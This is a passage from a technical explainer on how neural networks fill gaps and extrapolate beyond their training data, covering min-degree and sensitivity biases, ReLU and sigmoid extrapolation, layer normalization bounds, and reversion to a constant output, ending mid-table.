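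The other two theorems concern linear networks whose features change during training, and they cover only a frozen variable c. The correct output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, so the only open question is how much of the constant the network produces through c. In a diagonal linear network, the coefficient of each input is a product of two or more weights, one per layer, while the constant term is a single weight b. Abbe and colleagues prove that, for any chosen limit, if all weights start at random values between −α and α with α small enough, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps fits the data and leaves the coefficient of c below that limit.

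A small example shows why. Let the output be b + u·v·c, with the correct answer 1, c = +1 throughout training, b starting at 0, and u and v both starting at α. Training changes b in proportion to the error, but it changes u in proportion to the error times v, and v in proportion to the error times u. While u and v are tiny, they barely change, so the change in b removes most of the error. Solving for the training dynamics exactly gives u = v = α·eᵇ, so training ends when b + α²·e²ᵇ = 1. The output at c = −1 is then −0.16 for α = 0.5, 0.87 for α = 0.1, and 0.999 for α = 0.01. A network that starts with fairly large weights can therefore get the sign wrong even though the theorem covers its architecture.

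The third theorem covers a fully connected linear network with two layers, in which every input feeds every hidden unit. The weights of c again receive the same gradients as a bias, here the first layer's. Abbe and colleagues show that the last layer's bias learns the whole constant while all other weights are still small, and that the rest of the network then learns how the output depends on the other inputs. They also show that the contribution of c stays negligible throughout. The proof requires that the correct output depend on at least one other input and that the last layer's starting weights have a larger sum of squares than the first layer's. They conjecture the same for deeper linear networks.

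These theorems also give the size of the error. If the correct output depends on c with coefficient β, the network still learns to ignore c, so its output at c = −1 is off by 2β. The average squared error there is 4β² plus a small remainder.

None of the three proofs covers a nonlinear network that learns its features. The random features theorem applies to any unseen combination of a few inputs, but it assumes that the hidden units stay fixed. The linear theorems allow the hidden layers to change, but linear networks cannot represent products of inputs. A later section covers Abbe and colleagues' Transformer experiments and other tests on trained networks.

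### Where the degree preference weakens or fails

The activation function can remove the preference for single inputs over products. If a hidden unit squares its sum, (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)² contains the terms 2b·w₁·x₁ and 2·w₁w₂·x₁x₂. The bias b is random and typically about as large as w₂, so single inputs and products of two have equal strength. A frozen variable c then has s = 1 in the two-weight model, so if x₁ and c·x₁ both fit the training data, the model outputs 0 at c = −1.

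The common ReLU activation lies in between. It expresses a product of three, five or any larger odd number of inputs about as weakly as a product of one more input, which is more weakly than the d⁻ᵏ rule predicts. A ReLU random features model therefore learns a product of two inputs instead of a product of three when both fit the training data, but it has no such bias toward a product of three over a product of four.

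Abbe and colleagues show this with the target x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅, with x₀ fixed at +1 during training. In a simulation with ReLU units, the network learned x₁x₂ in place of x₀x₁x₂, but gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal coefficients. If x₀ flips to −1, these last two terms cancel, and the output no longer depends on x₃, x₄ and x₅. With the activation function (1 + z)⁶, the network learned the min-degree interpolator for both terms of the target.

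The size of the gradient steps also affects which function is chosen. The two theorems on linear networks assume infinitesimal steps, and Abbe and colleagues report that very large learning rates can leave part of a higher-degree term in the learned function.

The result also depends on the two-valued encoding of the inputs. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied random features models whose inputs can be any real numbers. If the hidden weights are scaled toward zero while d stays fixed, and the activation is a polynomial with no missing terms, the model still approaches a function of the lowest degree that fits. With hidden weights of the usual size and d growing, it need not do so. In their counterexample, the correct output is always 1, x₁ is always 1 in training, and each other input takes at least three values. With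 the activation (1 + z)², the model approaches

f(x) = (2/5)·x₁ + 3/5

The constant function 1 has a lower degree, but at x₁ = −1 this model outputs 0.2.

The difference comes from the squares of the inputs. If xⱼ is ±1, then xⱼ² is always 1 and doesn't need to be canceled. If xⱼ takes three values, xⱼ² varies, and the output weights have to cancel it for every input. The squared weights of each hidden unit add up to nearly 1, so canceling all the squares also cancels most of the constant. The remaining constant has a squared strength of about 6/d, against 4/d for x₁, which gives the split into 3/5 and 2/5.

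Pushkin and colleagues also found that encoding the values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane restores the min-degree result for growing d. The two-valued case is an instance of this encoding, with the points +1 and −1. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on how an engineer represents the data as well as on which condition is missing.

### Parity and longer problems

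Suppose each input is a string of +1s and −1s, training covers every string with at most r entries equal to −1, and testing includes strings with more. Abbe and colleagues use this as a simple model of length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. They prove that for any function on these strings, exactly one function of degree r or less, the min-degree interpolator, matches it on all the training data. If the target is the parity of k entries, meaning their product, and k is larger than r, the interpolator's average squared error is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient "k − 1 choose r".

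The smallest example is x₁x₂ with (−1, −1) missing from training. The min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which outputs −3 at the missing input instead of +1. The error grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For the parity of 15 inputs, suppose training includes all 32,768 possible inputs except the one with fifteen −1s. The only way to remove the degree-15 term without changing any training output is to add (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x₁₅). This changes the output at the missing input by 2¹⁵, from −1 to 32,767. A network biased toward low-degree functions fails on longer problems however well it fits the short ones, because a lower-degree function fits the short ones too.

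The min-degree rule also does not account for symmetry. If a target stays the same when its inputs rotate by one position, its min-degree interpolator may not, because the gap in the data affects only some of the inputs. The network's behavior on the other positions contains the evidence needed to fill the gap correctly, but the min-degree rule does not use it.

### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that change its output when flipped one at a time, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For functions with outputs other than ±1, the definition adds up the squared changes in output and divides by 4. Average sensitivity is closely related to the degree profile:

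average sensitivity = 1·m₁ + 2·m₂ + 3·m₃ + …

where mₖ is again the sum of squared coefficients at degree k. The parity of n bits has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible. A function that copies its first bit has 1, the majority of n bits has roughly √n, and a randomly chosen function has about n/2.

Average sensitivity and the min-degree rule both penalize high-degree terms, but they weight them differently and can favor different functions on the same unseen inputs. For example, the three-vote majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5, while the min-degree interpolator has 2.5 because the interpolator's output goes beyond ±1.

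| How the gap at x₁ = x₂ = −1 is filled | x₃ = +1 | x₃ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| True majority | −1 | −1 |
| Min-degree interpolator | +1 | −3 |
| Random features, 15 inputs, strengths exactly d⁻ᵏ | 0.98 | −2.52 |
| Lowest average sensitivity | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest average sensitivity, outputs restricted to ±1 | +1 | −1 |

*Outputs for the votes missing from training, given a perfect fit to the others.*

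Every rule gives an output with the same sign as x₃, which is the wrong sign when x₃ = +1. The size of the output differs between rules, so a bias toward low sensitivity is not the same as the min-degree rule.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measured the sensitivity of random, untrained networks, mostly on 20-bit strings. Sensitivity here is the probability that flipping one random input bit changes the output, which is about 1/2 for a randomly chosen function. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the Transformers' sensitivities were heavily concentrated near zero. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, had higher sensitivity, but still below 1/2. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both types had low sensitivity, and Transformers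 again had the lower values.

The same pattern held after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until the networks made no mistakes. Random labels follow no rule, and there are about a trillion 40-bit strings, so the data barely constrained the sensitivity of the trained networks. Sensitivity started low in both types and rose during training, but it ended much lower in the Transformers than in the LSTMs. Since both types fit their training data, the difference must come from the architecture and the way it trains.

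### Why Transformers resist sensitive functions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this preference to the shape of the loss around each solution. A Transformer's attention combines information from different input positions by taking weighted averages. In an average over n positions, one bit usually accounts for about 1/n of the result, so the network has to magnify this small difference for its output to change completely when one bit flips.

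Layer normalization can make a network very sensitive to small differences. It works like batch normalization but rescales the values at a single position, so it magnifies small differences when the standard deviation of those values is almost zero. But the weights have to be set very precisely to keep the standard deviation that small. A tiny random change to the weights usually increases it, which removes the magnification and the sensitivity.

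Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a random change of a given small size to the weights. For Transformers with ±1 outputs that are sufficiently wide relative to their depth, they prove that, as inputs become long, sharpness is at least

(average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width)

This holds for arbitrarily small weight changes, provided the inputs are long enough. For parity the first term is 1, which equals the squared change from replacing every ±1 output with 0. For majority it is about 1/√n, which approaches 0 as the inputs get longer, so the theorem implies no obstacle for majority. In Transformers trained on 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity but stayed orders of magnitude lower for majority and two other low-sensitivity functions.

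The connection to unseen inputs also assumes that gradient descent tends to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. If so, it should fill gaps in the data with low-sensitivity functions. Hahn and Rofin tested this with random functions on 10 bits. They trained Transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and used them to label the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and smaller training sets led to lower sensitivity. New Transformers trained on all 1,024 strings also had lower sharpness when they learned the completed functions rather than the originals.

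This is only indirect evidence about a frozen variable. The theorem extends to partial training sets on average over randomly selected sets, but a data set in which c is always +1 is far from random. A network can also have low average sensitivity and still depend heavily on c, since c is only one of n bits. The proof concerns the loss around finished solutions, not how training reaches them, and it applies to encoders, which are Transformers in which each position can attend to all the others. Language models mostly use decoders, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones.

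### Real preference or mere abundance

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, counted the strings with sensitivity zero instead of averaging sensitivity over all strings. A string has sensitivity zero if no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the function that outputs its first input bit, even though that function's average sensitivity is only 1. Majority has exponentially many.

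Their theorem concerns encoders with random weights and a layer normalization that divides by the exact standard deviation. If a Transformer has L layers and a vector of D numbers at each position, then with probability 1 it has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) sensitivity-zero strings of length N for all sufficiently large N. It follows that a Transformer with random weights has probability zero of computing parity at every length with a fixed margin of confidence.

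The result is stricter when a small constant is added to the variance, as implementations usually do, because the constant limits the magnification. For long enough inputs, no single flip can then change the answer, so the only functions the network can recognize with a fixed margin are constant.

Random Transformers have more strings of sensitivity zero than a typical function does, so how common such strings are among all functions can't fully explain the bias toward them. Kövér and colleagues show this by comparing a random Transformer with a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string by a coin flip. In the coin-flip function, a given string has sensitivity zero with probability 2⁻ᴺ, since all N of its neighbors must have the same value as it. There are 2ᴺ strings, so on average one of them has sensitivity zero, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. For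 a random Transformer that probability is 1. The difference in the number of such strings is stronger evidence, because a coin-flip function has about one at any length, while the Transformer's number grows at least as a power of N.

A weakness of the theorem is that it applies only to long inputs. With D = 4,096 and L = 32, typical values for a language model with 7 billion weights, the lower bound is about N⁵⁹. The total number of strings, 2ᴺ, is smaller than that until N exceeds roughly 530, so the bound cannot hold for shorter strings. Transformers easily learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, although the theorem rules this out for long enough inputs. The experiments are stronger evidence for the lengths people use. Under four ways of drawing the starting weights, the sensitivities of random Transformers were heavily skewed toward zero, and the skew persisted after training.

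### The probability of a function before any training

Each setting of the weights computes some function, so a random initialization amounts to drawing a function at random. Let P(f) be the probability of drawing f. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, reports for networks with two-valued inputs that this probability is at most about

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f))

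where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f in bits. The exact value of K is uncomputable, and estimates use substitutes such as how far a compression program can shorten the function's list of outputs. The exponent a depends on the variance of the starting weights. It is 1 at low variance, which Mingard calls the ordered regime, and falls below 1 at high variance, in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs tend to grow from layer to layer.

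The value a = 1 matters because there are about 2ᴷ functions with a description length of K bits. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the total probability is about the same at every level of complexity, even though there are far fewer simple functions. If a = 0.5, the total at level K is about 2^(K/2) before normalization, and complex functions have almost all of the probability. Each complex function is still less likely than each simple one, but there are too many complex functions for this preference to have much effect. Mingard finds that networks in the chaotic regime generalize poorly for this reason.

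He also reports that the probabilities follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most likely function has 1/n the probability of the most likely one. This agrees with a = 1, since a function with a description length of K bits ranks below about 2ᴷ simpler ones.

The distribution P(f) also gives a prediction about unseen inputs. If one draws random networks and keeps only those that fit the training data perfectly, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a function f is P(f) divided by the total probability of all functions that fit. The ratio of the probabilities of two functions that both fit is therefore the same as before training. If f ignores c, and g matches f when c = +1 but gives the opposite answer when c = −1, more data with c = +1 leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the probabilities equaled the bound and g needed 10 more bits to describe, f would be 1,024 times as likely as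 g at a = 1, but 32 times as likely at a = 0.5.

Bhattamishra and colleagues treat training as if it drew random networks until one fit the data. Training doesn't work this way, but they cite earlier work by Mingard and others, who found that gradient descent reaches functions with roughly the probabilities that random drawing would give, across a range of architectures and data sets. Mingard shows that training wide networks with small random batches approximates this drawing, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features. Predictions from P(f) are therefore best supported in much the same setting as the kernel formula.

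The bound on P(f) is also only an upper limit, so a function with a short description may still be very unlikely. Parity, the clearest example, can be described in one line, but it has the highest possible degree and sensitivity, and almost no random Transformer computes it on long inputs. So a network may not follow a function on inputs absent from training, even if the function is simple to state and fits the training data.

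## Inputs far from the training data: theorems and measurements

The preferences for low frequency, low degree and low sensitivity describe how a network fills gaps between inputs like those in training. But the network from the first section, trained on temperatures from 0 to 30 and then given 400, has training data on only one side of the new input. Its output there depends on its activation function and on whether it has normalization layers. It also depends on whether the new input is larger than the training inputs or only unlike them, and results for these two cases seem to contradict each other.

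### Straight lines beyond the data

Consider a network with one input, two ReLU units and training data between 0 and 30:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x − 20)

The slope is 1 up to x = 20, where the second unit switches on. No unit switches on or off beyond that point, so the slope stays at 0.5. The output is 25 at x = 30 and 210 at x = 400.

In any ReLU network, each hidden unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero. As long as the same units are active, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a convex region, and a straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it. Because the number of patterns is finite, a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, where the output changes at a constant rate along the ray. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for fully connected,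 convolutional and residual networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

That argument doesn't establish how far out the straight line begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it begins almost as soon as the data end. They fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions outside the training range, and the fit was nearly perfect (R² above 0.99) in every case. For very wide networks with one hidden layer and the squared-error loss, they also proved that the difference between the slope at distance t along a ray and its final value shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

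This rate follows from the random starting weights. Along a ray in direction v, a unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off at distance −b/(w·v). If b and w·v are independent draws from the same normal distribution, about 25% of units switch beyond distance 1, 3% beyond distance 10 and 0.3% beyond distance 100. Training barely moves the weights of a very wide network, so the switching points stay close to their initial positions and few lie far out.

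A ReLU network can therefore only extrapolate a target that is straight along rays. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which has a kink at the origin but is straight on either side.

Even when the target is linear, the network has to learn the right slope in each direction. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network learns a linear target everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. An ordinary linear model needs less coverage. For the target y = x, the single example x = 1 fixes its one weight. In a wide ReLU network without biases, opposite inputs have zero similarity, so this example leaves the output at x = −1 at its starting value.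 With a second example at x = −1, the network learns the target everywhere.

When Xu and colleagues held one input variable fixed in the training data, the error on linear targets outside that data was much larger than when the data covered all directions. They connect this to spurious correlations, as in a collection of photographs where camels appear only in deserts. Such a collection lacks some combinations of features, and therefore some directions.

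Changing a network's inputs can sometimes make a curved target linear. A network that receives sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x needs only a weighted sum to compute sin(x) at any distance. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a network trained on sin(x) between −π and π. A periodic function and a polynomial can both match the data there to any chosen accuracy but differ outside that range, so the choice of inputs supplies information that the data lack. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that networks operating on graphs predicted well on graphs of unseen sizes when the architecture already contained the task's nonlinear steps, such as taking a minimum, leaving the trained parts only linear functions to learn.

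### Other activation functions, and inputs near the origin

The tanh and sigmoid activations level off for large inputs, and a network built from them levels off too. Dakhmouche and Gorji proved this for networks with one input in *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025). As x grows, each weighted sum in the first layer either stays constant or changes linearly with x, in which case its activation approaches a fixed limit exponentially fast. The next layer therefore receives constants plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially, and the same holds for each layer after it. The output converges to a constant as x goes to plus infinity and generally to a different constant as x goes to minus infinity.

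These constants can be far from the outputs at the edge of the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. The sigmoid network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target never exceeds 9 in that range. The ReLU network roughly continued along the line 6x − 9, the tangent to the parabola at x = 3.

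Rocha and colleagues also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in Transformers, and found growth on both sides. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, so a single unit behaves like z for large positive inputs and like zero for large negative ones. A network can still grow on both sides because units with a positive input weight grow as x goes to plus infinity, and units with a negative input weight grow as x goes to minus infinity. A network normally needs both kinds to fit x².

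In the main example, 34 of the 64 hidden units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The network's output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the target is 40,000. Across 15 training runs with widths from 4 to 128, the outputs of 14 networks grew on both sides. In the remaining network, every input weight ended up positive, so the output on the left returned to a constant, the output bias. These experiments show how GELU units combine in small networks with a single input, but they didn't test Transformers.

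Inputs far from the training data are usually far from the origin too, but not when all the data lies far to one side of the origin. For example, if a network reads temperatures in kelvin and its training data runs from 273 to 303, the origin is far outside the data. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) analyzes the limit in which all the training inputs move infinitely far away in one direction. For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, it derives that the learned function is quadratic near the origin. The slope keeps changing there because many units switch on or off close to the origin, while almost none do far from it. The result is purely theoretical, and Kim notes that the curvature can vanish in some directions. Engineers commonly shift inputs so that their average is zero, which places the data around the origin and avoids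 this case.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides each result by their sum. Along a ray, each score of a ReLU network eventually changes linearly with distance, and the class whose score has the largest slope ends up with the highest score. If there are two classes, with scores 2t and t at distance t, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). That is 73% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10.

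Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU classifier's highest probability approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction, as long as no linear region gives two classes exactly the same weights on the inputs. Nothing in training ensures that the winning class makes sense there, and dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out. Radial basis function networks avoid this problem because each score is a sum of terms that decay with the distance to a training example. Far from the data all scores approach zero, so the classes become equally probable.

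Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying random noise images by larger and larger factors until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). When they then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, the classifier's confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the images.

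They also trained classifiers to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including the most misleading variant they could find near each one. The median factor rose to about 3·10¹⁵ for digits and 45 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. This training can therefore greatly postpone the rise in confidence, but the network's outputs still follow straight lines far from the data.

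### One normalization step bounds the output

Layer normalization removes most information about the size of an input. If the input becomes 100 times larger, the first layer's sums and the standard deviation that divides them both become about 100 times larger, so the normalized values hardly change.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyzes infinitely wide networks after training has converged. For fully connected ReLU networks without normalization, it constructs finite training sets for which the output, averaged over random initializations, has no upper limit. With at least one layer normalization anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded at every distance from the training data, whatever that data is.

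The proof uses the kernel formula from the section on exactly solvable models. Averaged over random starts, the initial output is zero, so the formula reduces to K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·y. Normalization keeps the similarity of any two inputs below some constant C. With n training examples and correct answers of size at most M, standard inequalities then give

|average output at x| ≤ n·C·M / λ

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X). It is small when the kernel can hardly tell some training inputs apart, and the theorem assumes that it isn't zero. The bound printed in the paper grows only with the square root of M. That can't be right in general, because doubling all the correct answers doubles the average output, but the bound is finite in either version.

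Even without the theorem, any single network that sends its whole signal through a normalization step has bounded outputs once its weights are fixed, because the normalized values always have the same overall size. Training adds a bound that depends on the data. Ziomek and colleagues show that fitting the data doesn't guarantee such a bound, since for any number, some network with layer normalization fits the training data as well as possible and still has an output larger than that number for some input. They extend the theorem to almost all common activation functions, and to other architectures that begin with a linear layer followed directly by layer normalization. A Transformer with a residual connection around its first normalization step doesn't meet the condition on the first two layers.

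Their toy tests used networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, networks without normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with normalization soon leveled off. The position of the normalization step made little difference. Leveling off is wrong for the straight line, and they don't claim that bounded outputs are correct.

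Layer normalization did help on a dataset of proteins. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.50 with layer normalization and 0.31 without. Both kinds of network performed about equally well on small proteins. The networks without normalization made more extreme predictions, and their errors grew faster with protein size.

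### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

Growing confidence doesn't match what researchers often see with real images. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to approach a constant. That constant is often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest training loss for a model that ignores its input. It depends on the loss:

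- For the cross-entropy loss, which is standard in classification, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 10%.
- For the squared error, it is the average correct answer.
- For the Gaussian loss, where the network predicts both a value and its uncertainty, it is the average answer together with the overall spread of the answers.

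In the third case, the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the explanation that such inputs simply make all outputs smaller.

Kang and colleagues trained on eight datasets. Six contain photographs of objects and animals, skin lesions, or faces. The other two are CIFAR-10, which contains small images, and a set of Amazon reviews. The test sets differed from the training data by including added corruptions, drawings and sketches instead of photographs, subtypes of a class that were absent from training, patients from other countries, or reviews by other customers. The image models were convolutional networks, and the review model was DistilBERT, a small Transformer.

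To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. For images, the classifier used features from a separate pretrained network. The score is the average probability the classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured how far each network's outputs were from the optimal constant solution, with five training runs per model. Across the datasets and all three losses, outputs tended to be closer to the constant when the score was higher.

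Kang and colleagues point out a weakness in the score. A test set made up of one common type of training image would be easy to tell apart from the full training set, although the network should handle it well. The evidence for Transformers is thinner than for convolutional networks. It comes only from the reviews, where the researchers kept only test reviews the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger. Models are usually less sure of their mistakes, so this selection may itself have moved the outputs toward the constant.

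The loss determines whether reverting to a constant is useful. Kang and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, naming any particular class earns 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5 on average, so a model that predicts rewards reverts toward abstaining. On four datasets, such agents abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, and their reward advantage over ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained, grew. A later section covers a similar effect in the answers of language models.

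### How unfamiliar features shrink

Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to the trained weight matrices. Each matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar input overlap less with these directions, so less of the signal gets through. This reduction compounds across layers. If each of four layers passed on only half the usual squared size, one sixteenth would be left at the end. The output then comes mostly from the bias terms, which don't depend on the input.

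They checked this in a four-layer network trained on MNIST digits, which they rotated to make them unfamiliar, and in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with added noise. They made three measurements:

- The signal that a layer passes on, relative to its size on training inputs, fell in the later layers as rotation or noise increased.
- The share of a feature vector that lay along the weight matrix's strongest directions fell as well.
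- When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, so that only the constants remained, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern on sketches and drawings. So did smaller networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

Kang and colleagues' theory covers a simpler case, ReLU networks without biases trained to separate two classes by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. If the network fits the training data well, its features on familiar inputs must have at least a certain size. If it is also deeper and wider than the task requires, each layer ends up close to rank one, so it responds to essentially one direction. They prove that if the features of unfamiliar inputs have little overlap with this direction in any layer, the average output on those inputs is small, up to a remainder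 set by the depth and an unspecified constant. If the last layer has a bias, it is proportional to the sum of the ±1 labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the optimal constant solution if those examples have the same class balance as the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar features have little overlap with the network's preferred direction. Their measurements support this, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and they describe two cases in which it fails. In the first, they altered digits slightly to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. These adversarial inputs were easy to tell apart from the training data, but the outputs moved away from the constant, and the features were larger than normal in all layers. In the second, a network that estimated age from faces reverted toward the constant on blurred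 pictures, but its estimates rose under impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the input was unfamiliar but contained something the network already used and responded to as usual.

### Larger inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A ReLU network whose only bias b is in the last layer shows how both accounts can be right. Doubling the input of such a network doubles everything before the bias, so

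f(x) = b + r·h(u)

where r is the size of the input, u is its direction, and h(u) is the network's response to that direction. Hein and colleagues kept u fixed and let r grow, which makes the output grow in proportion. The theory of Kang and colleagues limits the size of the inputs, and most of their shifts change mainly u. Rotating a digit, for example, moves the pixels around but hardly changes their overall size. If the response to an unfamiliar direction is close to zero, the output is close to b.

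Suppose b = 0, training inputs have size 1, and the score is 5 for a familiar direction and 0.05 for an unfamiliar one. The classifier's confidence is then 99.3% on the familiar input and 51% on the unfamiliar one. Making the unfamiliar input 100 times larger raises its score to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%.

Hein and colleagues' measurements show both effects. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99.1% on digits, 82% on letters, 65% on clothing and 46% on noise, all at ordinary pixel values. Noise images had to be scaled up by a median factor of only 1.5 to reach 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10 the drop was smaller, from 95% on its own test images to 83% on noise, far above the 10% of the optimal constant solution. The tendency to revert therefore varies in strength between datasets.

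The kernel formula gives the same picture. Ziomek and colleagues note that with very many input variables, most pairs of inputs are nearly at right angles, and the kernel is then roughly constant for inputs of moderate size. In the simplest version, every training input has similarity 1 with itself and k with all others, and a new input also has similarity k with each of them. For n training examples, the formula then gives

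average output = (average correct answer) · n·k / (1 − k + n·k)

In the ReLU kernel from the section on exactly solvable models, inputs at right angles have a similarity of 0.16. The output for an unfamiliar input is then 95% of the average training answer with 100 examples, and 99.5% with 1,000. That average is the constant prediction that minimizes squared error. If the new input is ten times larger, its similarities are also ten times larger, and the output is about ten times the average.

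According to Rocha and colleagues, a network's output diverges far from the training data if the network has few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization, and reverts to a constant if it has many inputs, normalization layers or a softmax output. The first claim agrees with the experiments, but a softmax output doesn't prevent extreme confidence, since it only limits probabilities to 1, and Hein's classifiers gave probabilities of almost exactly 1. Rocha and colleagues also consider reversion more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middle value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

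| Network | New input | Output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU, no normalization | Ever larger along a ray | Straight line; a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 | Theorems for ReLU; small tests for GELU |
| Tanh or sigmoid | Ever larger | Levels off at a constant, not necessarily the optimal one | Theorem for one input; small tests |
| At least one layer normalization | Ever larger | Bounded | Theorem for infinite width; small tests |
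| Deep networks for images or text | Unfamiliar, ordinary size | Tends toward the optimal constant solution | Eight datasets |
| The same networks | Unfamiliar, but with features the network uses | Can move away from that constant | Adversarial digits; noisy faces |

*Behavior far from the training data, by architecture and type of change.*

Two studies from 2026 examined how well such theories describe inputs at realistic distances. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* analyzes trained networks with a kernel that sums gradient similarity throughout training. By this account, inputs unlike the training data should receive weak or ambiguous corrections. In a network trained on the digits 0 to 4, gradients separated those five classes cleanly but left 5 to 9 mixed together.

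In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied Transformers that read a table of labeled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They fine-tuned the last part of such a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on familiar rows. This should be easier if the batch is unfamiliar, because its gradients then interfere less with those of the familiar rows. Their theorem guarantees the difference only for extreme shifts, and its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. When they measured the interference directly, it was still lower for the shifted data on nine of the ten.

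Flipping a frozen variable is a much milder change than any of these. With ten inputs of ±1, the size of the input stays the same, and the new input matches its nearest training example on nine of the ten values. Neither the straight line nor the constant predicts the output there, so the output depends on how strongly the trained network uses the flipped variable.

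## Controlled experiments: training with one condition withheld

The theorems on degree, sensitivity and distance describe simplified models, or limits such as infinite width. In controlled experiments, researchers train ordinary networks on data with every example of some condition removed, then test them on that condition. The tasks are small enough that the researchers know the correct outputs for the removed cases and can work out what each theory implies for them.

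### Three targets on 15 bits

Abbe and colleagues tested their min-degree theorems on inputs of 15 bits, each +1 or −1. There are only 32,768 such inputs, so a network can train on every one that lacks the withheld condition. After training, they ran the network on all 32,768 inputs and computed the coefficient of each product of bits. This identified which function the network had learned, out of the many that fit the training data perfectly. They repeated each experiment 10 times and averaged the results.

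The simplest of their three targets is the product x₀x₁, with x₀ = x₁ = −1 withheld. Every fit that uses only these two bits has the form

(1 − α)·(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + α·x₀x₁

where α is the leakage, the share of the higher-degree term that survives. At the withheld inputs this equals −3 + 4α, so α = 0 gives the min-degree interpolator and α = 1 the correct output.

| Target | Withheld condition | Correct output there | Min-degree interpolator's output there |
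|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | +1 | −3 |
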